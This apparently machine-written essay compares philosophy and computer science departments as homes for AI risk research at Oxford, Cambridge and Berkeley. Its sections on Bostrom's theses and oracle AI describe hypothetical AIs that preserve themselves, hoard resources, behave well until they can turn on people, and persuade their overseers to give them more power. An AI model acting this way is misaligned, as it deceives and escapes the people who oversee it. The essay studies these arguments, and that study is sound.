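# Philosophy Departments and Computer Science Departments as Homes for AI Risk Research

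## What a host department decides for a research centre

AI risk research is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause very large harm, including human extinction or a loss of human control, and of how to prevent it. It belongs partly to the wider study of existential risk, which covers any risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, whether from AI, an engineered pandemic or nuclear war. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, sees the problem as one of control. It argues that AI researchers design machines to achieve objectives, but people cannot predict the solutions that a machine more capable than themselves will find, and some of those solutions could cause irreversible harm.

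Alignment is the part of AI risk research that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. More intelligence would not solve the problem by itself if capability and goals are independent, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. People also state their goals badly. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who founded CHAI, calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. In an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People take it to mean a machine that knows precisely what they want, which he thinks is unattainable.

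Universities have housed AI risk research in very different parts of the institution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. Cambridge followed with two centres led from the humanities. Huw Price, Jaan Tallinn and Martin Rees founded the first, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2021), which began under CRASSH, a humanities research centre (*Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*). The second, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), launched in October 2016 (Price, *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*). CHAI started the same year within the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), a laboratory for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

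| Centre | Founded | Founders and their fields | Host department | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | 2005 | Nick Bostrom, philosophy | Faculty of Philosophy | Closed in April 2024 |
| CSER, Cambridge | 2012 | Huw Price, philosophy; Martin Rees, astrophysics; Jaan Tallinn, software | CRASSH at first; now the School of Arts and Humanities | Active |
| CFI, Cambridge | 2016 | Huw Price, philosophy | School of Arts and Humanities | Active |
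| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 | Stuart Russell, computer science | BAIR, in computer science | Active |

### The powers of a host

A research centre can have its own name, donors and website and still be a small part of a faculty administratively. Its host department is the faculty or department that employs its staff and approves its appointments, grants and students. The most detailed evidence on how these powers work is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the Oxford centre by one of its own researchers. It represents only the centre's side, and Sandberg warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

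A host department affects whom a research centre can appoint. In FHI's early years, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and some of the people it hired had to produce work that those academics could follow. Sandberg called senior hires from disciplines other than philosophy "nearly impossible to arrange". Junior hires were easier, and FHI took on Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The barrier to senior hires probably had a larger effect than one would expect from the number of posts involved, because professors supervise doctoral students and speak for a subject within their field.

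Doctoral admissions work similarly. From 2018 FHI offered scholarships to Oxford doctoral students whose research fitted its own, and the holders were studying law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, among other subjects. FHI could pay for a computer scientist's training, but the student took the degree in another department. At Cambridge, CFI already had master's students in 2023 but was still "keen to establish a PhD programme", according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has housed both Cambridge centres since that year, now runs both master's and PhD programmes. CHAI had its own doctoral students. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by its student researchers in the twelve months to April 2023, and four completed doctorates.

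A host also controls whether a centre may raise money and how fast it can spend it. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. Much of the money stayed unspent. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments and then its freeze on hiring and fundraising, which began in 2020. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails written and read to release a single small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Sandberg concedes that FHI was partly at fault because it invested too little in university politics to keep a stable relationship with the faculty.

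The host department also controls space and computing. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff in crowded offices, which was uncomfortable but no obstacle to philosophy. Machine learning experiments have greater needs, because training large neural networks takes expensive processors that a computer science laboratory has good reason to buy and share but a philosophy faculty has little other use for. It is hard to say how much this held back technical work at Oxford, some of which was mathematical and needed only a whiteboard.

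### What each discipline rewards

Philosophers mostly publish journal articles and books, and often write them alone. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lists seven books among its main works, four of them by a single author. Of the fifteen papers it lists on existential and catastrophic risk, nine have one author, and Bostrom wrote seven of those. By Sandberg's figures, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Its tally had no category for conference papers.

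Readers test such work by conceptual argument. For example, the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of FHI's influence, lists the orthogonality thesis among the core concepts developed in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had no superintelligent machine to experiment on, so readers had to ask whether the premises were plausible, whether the conclusion followed, and whether anyone could construct a counterexample.

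Machine learning researchers publish their main results at selective, peer-reviewed conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Russell's report for 2022–23 lists twelve distinct works by him under "Journal Articles", but eight of them are in conference proceedings, including six at ICML or ICLR. He is the sole author of only one, an article in *Nature* calling for a ban on AI weapons.

The research came from teams in which doctoral students did much of the work. Eleven people, two of whom finished doctorates at CHAI that year, wrote a paper showing how to beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that Russell calls silly and says no human would fall for. A sceptic can check this experimental result by playing the games. Another paper on the list proves that, in a team of agents with interchangeable roles, if no small change to their shared strategy would improve the outcome, no agent can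 improve it by changing strategy alone. A third describes a software library for imitation learning, in which a program learns by copying demonstrations. Many machine learning papers rest on experiments alone, but Russell wants proof that a system will behave well across a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones.

Two centres are too few to represent two disciplines, and the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. FHI lists eight works under AI safety, and only two have a single author. One of the others, "Safely interruptible agents", appeared at a computer science conference. So researchers employed by a philosophy faculty adopted machine learning's habits when they wrote for readers in that field. The host department could still decide how much those habits would count. A panel of philosophers knows how to judge a monograph, but may reasonably struggle to judge one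 author's share of a conference paper with eleven authors. A panel of computer scientists would have the opposite problem.

### The Research Excellence Framework

British departments have a further reason to care about the form of their members' work. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is a periodic national assessment in which panels of experts grade university research subject by subject. It ran in 2014 and 2021, and the results of the next round are due in December 2029. According to REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025), the funding bodies use the grades to distribute around £2 billion a year. Research outputs will carry 55% of the weight, engagement and impact 25%, and strategy, people and research environment 20%. The panel reports what share of each department's submission reached each of four starred levels.

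The exercise has 34 subject units, each with its own panel. REF 2029's *Units of assessment* places Philosophy under arts and humanities, and Computer Science and Informatics under physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. *Appendix A*, a planning document that appears to concern the 2021 round, lists eleven units whose panels would receive citation counts as evidence, including computer science but not philosophy.

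In the 2021 REF, Oxford entered FHI's work on alignment under Philosophy, in the part that rewards effects on the wider world. The case study cites six pieces of research: Bostrom's book, a journal article, a book chapter, a research report and two conference papers. It marks only the article and the chapter as also listed among Oxford's research outputs, the part that carries the most weight. This supports only limited conclusions, because universities choose what to submit for many reasons and the rules leave room for work that crosses subjects. According to *Use of taxonomy*, a note on the computer science unit, universities may submit research there that also contributes to other disciplines, and the panel will assess it fairly. Sandberg attributes the pressure on FHI's early researchers to grant funders and appointment panels. Still, the REF gives a British philosophy faculty an ongoing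 financial reason to prefer work that philosophers will grade highly. Berkeley faces no comparable national exercise.

### What credibility with machine learning researchers could mean

Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was "any real science to AI safety", and that FHI's researchers responded partly by publishing at AI conferences. Acceptance at selective conferences is therefore one measure of credibility, but a limited one, because reviewers judge whether a result is new and correct. They can accept a paper on how machines infer human goals without considering extinction.

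Citations show whether other researchers used the work or at least mentioned it, but they include citations by critics. A philosophy book and an ICML paper can hardly be compared by citation count, because the two disciplines differ so much in size and pace. Faculty hiring is a more demanding test, because a department that appoints someone may be committing itself for decades. Of the four CHAI students who finished in 2022–23, one became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and the others went to Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, the safety research company FAR.ai and a postdoctoral post at BAIR. A low count of professors need not mean that universities rejected candidates, since industry was hiring from the same pool.

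Surveys can reach researchers who have never written about AI risk, which none of the other measures can. But people choose whether to respond, and someone may share a worry without having read anything from Oxford, Cambridge or Berkeley. Co-authorship is narrower and more concrete. Armstrong wrote "Safely interruptible agents" with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, so at least one researcher at a leading AI company thought the problem worth his time. The paper is better evidence than Orseau's praise for the collaboration, which the University of Oxford quotes in a document meant to win credit for Oxford. The same document reports that *Superintelligence* sold over 250,000 copies and was endorsed by Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Those are signs of public reach, but they don't show what people who train neural networks thought of the argument.

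Three universities are a very small sample, and they differ in many ways besides discipline. FHI began in 2005 with a philosopher as director. For its first few years it had three other salaried researchers, and its main funder, the Oxford Martin School, gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. CHAI began eleven years later, after neural networks had started to transform the field. Its founder had co-written a well-known AI textbook, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, and it was close to Silicon Valley. If CHAI's papers found a readier audience among machine learning researchers, any of these advantages might explain it, either alone or in combination with the host department.

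The cases are also not independent of one another. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became CSER's founding executive director. CFI had partners at Oxford and Berkeley from the start, and CHAI lists CFI as a partner organisation. The host's name can also be a poor guide to the kind of research done there. Since 2023, Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities has also housed the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build language and computer vision systems under a professor of natural language processing.

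## AI risk research begins in Oxford's philosophy faculty, 2005 to 2014

By 2003, before there was money for an institute, Nick Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He had a first degree in philosophy, mathematics, logic and AI, and had done postgraduate study in physics, computational neuroscience and philosophy. Ough (2025) writes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told Bostrom that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift up to then, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years.

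None of those events required a philosophy faculty. Martin cared more about the century ahead than about any discipline, and Bostrom's fellowship happened to be in philosophy. But the faculty did offer a sympathetic neighbour in the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which was founded in 2003 and shared offices with FHI in the institute's first years. Sandberg calls the centre a natural ally because its staff thought practical ethics could extend from bedside medicine to global policy and future generations.

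The idea of a dangerously capable machine was much older. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Forty years later, by Sandberg's account, most mainstream thinkers did not expect AI to progress quickly, and FHI was unusual in supposing that it could transform the world fairly soon. That would help explain why AI practitioners doubted that safety was a science, since an engineer who expects no powerful machine has little reason to study how to control one. Sandberg is an insider describing a view that proved right, so he may overstate how isolated FHI was. He also reports that FHI's surveys of experts, which began in 2011, found little consensus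 about where AI was heading.

### Papers that philosophers could judge

AI was a small part of the original plan for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Its founding web page listed four research programmes, two of them on improving human capacities and the ethics of doing so. The page mentioned AI once, alongside molecular manufacturing, as an example of a radical technology. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and the Uehiro Centre were responsible for the part on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve memory and thought.

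Oxford's philosophy faculty recruited some people with technical training. Anders Sandberg had a doctorate in computer science from Stockholm and had written his master's thesis on recognising gestures with neural networks, the method that later transformed AI. At his interview, he explained some neuroscience to faculty staff, but the faculty employed him to work on the ethics of enhancement. According to the University of Oxford Philosophy Faculty's *Anders Sandberg*, he spent 2006 and 2007 as a researcher on the ENHANCE project at the Uehiro Centre. Toby Ord, another early recruit, had moved from computer science to philosophy.

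FHI's few researchers had produced 40 journal papers by July 2007, almost two a month, and had another 32 in preparation. Sandberg says they felt "strongly constrained to produce papers that were academically legible", and some of the work served mainly to pay the bills. He quotes a comment from inside FHI that, because unrestricted money was short, staff had to chase academic grants that obliged them to do less relevant work. This makes it hard to separate the faculty's influence from the funders'. More unrestricted money would have freed FHI from the grants, but FHI would still have needed the approval of the outside academics on its appointment panels.

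In an interview for Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Niel Bowerman, assistant director of the institute (FHI) from 2015 to 2017, said the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. Some of FHI's technical work counted for little by the faculty's standard. According to FHI's *Archived Papers*, the institute issued some pieces itself because they were "too brief, technical, or far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. Its nine numbered reports from 2008 to 2013 include a survey on machine intelligence and a proposal, called utility indifference, for making a machine unconcerned about certain events.

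The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a case study for the 2014 REF, appeared under Philosophy and rested on five works. None is mainly about AI, although an edited collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), covers it among many other dangers. As evidence of the research's quality, the case study says that the journals and presses involved "do not publish work that is not of internationally recognized quality". The lack of focus on AI may partly reflect timing, since effects outside the university take years to appear and FHI's main AI papers were new.

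*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), one of the five works, illustrates the method. Bostrom proposed that if science and technology do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He then explained that this could be false because a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time, or because people might never develop it. Readers could test the claim by looking for further exceptions.

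### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) applied the same method to AI in *The Superintelligent Will*, which asks what a machine far more intelligent than any person would want. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where an agent could sit at nearly any point.

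The argument starts from the fact that a search for good plans can serve any goal. The skill that finds an efficient way to cure a disease could also find one to make paperclips or count grains of sand. Making the planner more skilful does not, on the face of it, change its goal. There are minor exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

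Bostrom gave several reasons why a sufficiently intelligent machine might not discover what is morally right, or might not act on it. The first draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also have a design so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires.

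Bostrom also borrowed an example from the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, in whose house he and Sandberg had lodged. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be an excellent planner, and planning is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

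Vincent Müller, who had earlier helped run FHI's AI conferences, co-wrote *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon 2021). The paper objects that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In its reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, which people make plausible by imagining general intelligence like a human's, only more of it. The second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and here people imagine a pure planner that never questions the goal it was given. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

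Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument is hard. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a machine that greatly exceeds humans in every cognitive respect should presumably be able to do so too. If "intelligence" means only planning, it covers programs such as AlphaGo, which Müller and Cannon use as an example. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person but has no information about anything beyond the board, and skill at Go alone would not make such a program a threat to humanity. Müller and Cannon accept that a badly designed or badly used planner could do great damage, but they do not think this amounts to the standard argument about superintelligence.

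The objection identifies a real gap, though I think it is weaker on reflection than on planning.

A machine that reviews its goals needs some standard to judge them by, and a defender of Bostrom can answer that this standard will come from the goals it already has. Philosophers have argued since Hume over whether reasoning alone can supply new ends. Bostrom's thesis is also more modest than many summaries of it. It concerns what is possible and leaves open which goals engineers are likely to produce. He noted that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent machine a particular goal would be easy in practice.

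### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This would make a machine's behaviour partly predictable even if it could have almost any final goal. Bostrom credited the idea to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had called these tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom described five such intermediate goals and the circumstances in which agents would have less reason to pursue them.

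| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive |
| Keeping its final goals | A later self with different goals would not pursue the present ones | Others may cooperate only if the agent adopts a goal they can trust |
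| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Learning is costly, and reliable advice may be available |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Development may cost more than it returns |
| Acquiring resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve most projects | Rivals may already hold them, or the agent may lack cheap ways to use them |

A modest final goal does not necessarily remove the problem. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips and always chooses the action with the highest expected value. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less expected value than the one before, but if using extra resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better option, it never has a reason to stop.

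Together, the two theses lead to the warning the paper is known for. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People are potential threats and are made of usable matter. The machine might cooperate with them while that produced more digits, then turn on them once it did not. If that is right, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, which is a problem for anyone hoping to establish safety by testing.

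Bostrom conceded that an agent unsure whether it had powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody fully understood. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology who joined FHI in 2011, later raised a deeper objection, criticising AI safety research for concentrating on agents. In a 2019 report he argued that many tasks do not need a system with goals of its own, and that a collection of specialised AI services would be closer to what engineers and companies were likely to build. This limits the number of systems to which instrumental convergence applies, but does not refute it. How reassuring this is depends on whether developers find goal-directed agents so useful that they build them anyway.

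### Confining an AI to answering questions

An obvious precaution is to build an "oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed various ways to control such a machine. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

The convergence argument suggests why. An oracle can affect the world through the people who act on its answers. If its goal were to answer as many questions correctly as possible, more computing power would help, and it might get that power by giving a persuasive answer. Confinement also makes the machine less useful, because people must carry out every plan themselves, and a competitor may not accept the delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this competitive pressure in another FHI report, *Racing to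 the Precipice* (2013). They found that developers may sacrifice caution for speed when the winner takes everything.

Arguments of this kind could refute the common assumption that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind, since one coherent counterexample is enough. But *The Superintelligent Will* contains no algorithms or experiments. Bostrom wrote that a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare, and he had no prototype of either. In a footnote he mentioned the practical difficulty of getting the right goals into a machine, the "value-loading problem," and referred readers elsewhere for preliminary notes on it. A philosophy referee could reasonably accept such a paper, but a machine learning researcher who wanted to work on the problem would have found little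 in it to implement.

### Parallel work outside universities

Some of these ideas had developed outside any university department. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who left high school to teach himself, worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and Bostrom had belonged to the same online community of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Bostrom sat on the institute's advisory board. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and he and Bostrom co-wrote a chapter on the ethics of AI. Ough sees their collaboration as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.

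Influence ran in both directions. FHI helped start the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006, which led to LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the later discussion of AI risk. *The Superintelligent Will* quotes Yudkowsky on its opening pages and cites him on how to give machines values. FHI and MIRI staff met in December 2012 to discuss future plans.

Some of the content of early AI risk research came from outside the philosophy faculty. Omohundro had published the core of the convergence argument four years before Bostrom's paper. Oxford contributed careful definitions, answers to philosophical objections, and publication in a refereed journal under a university's name. MIRI could hire researchers without the approval of an appointment panel, but without a faculty it could not train doctoral students or give its researchers academic standing.

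### From a chapter to *Superintelligence*

By 2010 FHI was winding down its work on human enhancement. The academic debate had settled into fixed positions, and the subject's likely effects over the coming years looked minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing because the risks from machines that could improve themselves were deeper and wider than he had expected, and he eventually made it a separate book. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts, and its members wrote related papers.

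Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, five years after he started it. A philosophy faculty was a good place for such a project because philosophers value monographs and FHI's staff did not have to teach. The book sets out the case for risk and distinguishes between machines that think faster than people, those that combine many minds, and those that think better. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. Sam Altman, the new head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. His praise shows that the argument had reached Silicon Valley, though he was an investor, not a machine learning researcher.

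FHI received new money as it shifted towards AI. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says that the school's direct funding ended in 2012, but Sandberg records a further £1.2 million from its programme on future technology between 2012 and 2014. Armstrong and Dewey joined at about the same time. Much of FHI's technical work in those years was formal models and proposals on paper.

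FHI also began to bring AI researchers to Oxford. The Winter Intelligence Conference in January 2011 was its first meeting explicitly about AI. Demis Hassabis spoke there for DeepMind, which he had recently co-founded, and participants received an early manuscript of *Superintelligence*. In December 2012 Oxford hosted AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. FHI followed it with a meeting on the impacts of such machines. Much of the success of these events was due to Müller, who had joined through the future technology programme.

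In September 2013 FHI hosted a conference called Philosophy and Theory of AI. Stuart Russell gave the keynote address, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett also took part. Russell, a leading computer scientist, was willing to discuss AI risk at a meeting organised by philosophers, three years before he founded a centre for it in his own department. He first used the term "alignment" in 2014, but the timing alone doesn't show that Oxford changed his mind.

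## Cambridge builds centres led from the humanities, 2012 to 2026

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Price recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. The two met Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had written a book about threats to civilisation almost a decade earlier. In November 2012 the three founded CSER at Cambridge, where Price held a chair in philosophy.

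The three founders had different plans, none of which centred on designing safer AI. According to CSER's account of a panel marking ten years since the taxi ride, Tallinn said one founder wanted strong links with the British government, another wanted the subject to have more impact in the world, and the third wanted in-depth academic research. The first plan was probably Rees's, since he had long pressed Cambridge to engage with large policy questions.

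Rees wanted a broad centre because he thought the main dangers to human survival now came from people and their technology, as he told the South China Morning Post. An engineered virus and an uncontrollable machine both fit that description. Price talked mostly about AI. He compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, which are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them (Millman, *Cambridge University boffins to combat rise of the machines*). Even so, the founders looked for advisers in law, policy and risk as well as computing. Tallinn thought the field lacked money, talent and reputation, and that academics would not risk their careers on it until it had all three.

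### Homes, money and staff

From 2014, CSER's first staff worked in space provided by its parent humanities centre, CRASSH. In 2016, CSER and the new CFI moved in beside a group of conservation organisations. In 2018, both centres took two floors of a building in central Cambridge, with room for more than 40 people. These details come from the *Unit-level environment template*, a statement that Cambridge's philosophers and historians of science wrote for the 2021 REF.

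CFI grew out of a grant application that CSER developed. The Leverhulme Trust gave it £10 million over ten years, as one of four centres funded through a competitive call, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering Intelligent Futures*. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) announced in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that Price would lead CFI with Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of machine learning. Nick Bostrom would run the Oxford branch, Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley. Three of these five were AI researchers, which made the original leadership more technical than the host would suggest.

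Cambridge's philosophers wanted the centres, and for the 2014 REF the Faculty of Philosophy listed a central role in developing CSER as one of its four research objectives. In 2021 it counted CFI's £10 million among the grants it had supported. By then the two centres had together raised more than £20 million. The University of Cambridge also wrote that CSER, with almost 20 researchers, was now larger than FHI. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 40 staff FHI had at its peak, although Oxford's hiring freeze had begun by then.

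Both centres now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, is CFI's academic director, and Rachel Adams is its executive director. Cave also co-directs the institute with Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing. Neither of CSER's two recent directors is a philosopher or a computer scientist. The historian Matthew Connelly took over in July 2023. His post was for five years, and CSER could fund it only with outside support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, a page about its grant to the centre. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and AI, succeeded him in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

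The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists 27 people in 2026, 20 of them at CFI and two at CSER. CFI studies only AI, so all 20 count as AI researchers in a broad sense, though they include a philosopher of medicine and a legal scholar. At CSER, Shahar Avin has worked largely on AI, and Amadae does so in part. The true figures are higher because the list omits some researchers, including the computer scientist Hernández-Orallo, who gives his post as CFI's director of research. In January 2025 CSER listed at least eight researchers besides its director, so either CSER has shrunk or the 2026 list omits several of its researchers.

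### Policy, ethics and the way people talk about AI

AI was one subject among many at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In early 2020 the centre reported six new peer-reviewed papers, and only one was mainly about AI. It dealt with when AI researchers should hold back results that others could misuse. Another modelled the Roman Empire's army, territory and coinage with differential equations, and concluded that the best way to prevent decline would have been to shrink the army and territory and stop debasing the coins under Marcus Aurelius. Three more covered the ethics of human extinction, household debt after disasters, and methods of estimating catastrophic risk, and the last was a bibliography.

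CFI worked only on AI, and much of its work was advising governments. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study for the 2021 REF, describes how Price suggested a new governance body to a House of Commons committee, which then recommended a standing commission on AI. Cave helped civil servants design the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up soon afterwards. A senior official wrote that Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme. This is strong testimony, but Cambridge asked for it for the REF, and the case study acknowledges that many other organisations were lobbying for such a body.

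CFI's ethicists argued that lists of principles were not enough, because principles conflict. A hospital that wants its software to be both accurate and private may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues wanted organisations to develop procedures for handling such trade-offs. Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh also objected to separating AI's near-term harms from its long-term dangers, since policy and research plans have to deal with both.

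Other work examined the stories people tell about AI. FHI had modelled a race between AI developers mathematically in 2013. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked whether merely describing AI as a race between nations could make developers less careful, and proposed more cooperative ways to frame it. Their paper won a prize at an AI ethics conference run by two computing societies. Cave and Kanta Dihal later argued that how people discuss AI can perpetuate racial prejudice. Such research needs people trained to analyse language and culture, and a humanities school is well placed to hire them.

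### The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence

CSER's best-known AI report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), began with a workshop that CSER and FHI organised in Oxford in February 2017. Experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism attended, and the report presents the results of the workshop and the organisers' further research. Of the 26 authors, seven gave FHI as an affiliation, four gave CSER and three worked at OpenAI.

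They considered only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out accidents, mass unemployment, and races in which developers neglect safety. This scope excluded the problem Bostrom had written about, a machine that causes harm in pursuit of its own goals, and let them draw on what security experts already knew.

Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI could make existing attacks cheaper. A criminal who wants to trick someone with a personal email has to research the victim first, and so must choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. AI could do the research and the writing, allowing the criminal to send many convincing messages. They also expected new kinds of attack, and attacks that were better targeted and harder to trace. Their examples from digital security, physical security and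 politics included automated hacking, swarms of small drones, and propaganda tailored to individuals.

They declined to predict whether attackers or defenders would win in the long run. They thought the most destructive attacks were also the least likely, because governments and large companies could probably afford good defences. Small firms, poor states and individuals would depend on protection built into ordinary products, which might require regulation. Restricting access to code would help only partly, because well-funded attackers could steal it.

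The four main recommendations were that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that AI researchers take possible misuse seriously, that the field borrow practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of expert join the discussion. The most contentious part concerned publication. Machine learning researchers usually share their methods and code openly, but Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment before publication, whether some should circulate only among trusted groups, and whether companies could let customers use a system without giving them its technical details.

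In early 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a second REF case study, overstates CSER's role when it says OpenAI did so "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". Brundage and colleagues raised delay as a question, and wrote that they wanted to encourage discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". Three of them worked at OpenAI, so the company may have brought the idea to their report as much as taken it from there. Still, policy researchers at two universities had worked out the options with staff at a leading AI company a year before it had to choose among them.

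### Measuring what machines can do

CFI also did technical work, mostly on tests of AI systems. It launched the Animal-AI Olympics in April 2019 under Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science. Developers knew the simulated arena and which mental abilities the competition would test, but the organisers did not set a specific task. The aim was to find out whether a program could adapt to unexpected changes in its surroundings as well as a simple animal can. GoodAI, a company in Prague, adopted the competition as its challenge for 2019. An engineer at Samsung said it gave his team a way to compare its motion-planning software with others.

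The centre's most substantial recent work in this line is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in 2026. Its 25 authors include Hernández-Orallo and John Burden, a computer scientist whom CSER hired as a postdoctoral researcher in 2020. The paper starts from a weakness in ordinary benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. If a model scores 79.8% on a mathematics benchmark, that average does not show which questions it will get wrong and gives little idea of how it will do on a different benchmark.

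Zhou and colleagues therefore rated the questions before testing the models. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above, to rate what a question requires. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover types of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

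The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. To check the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability.

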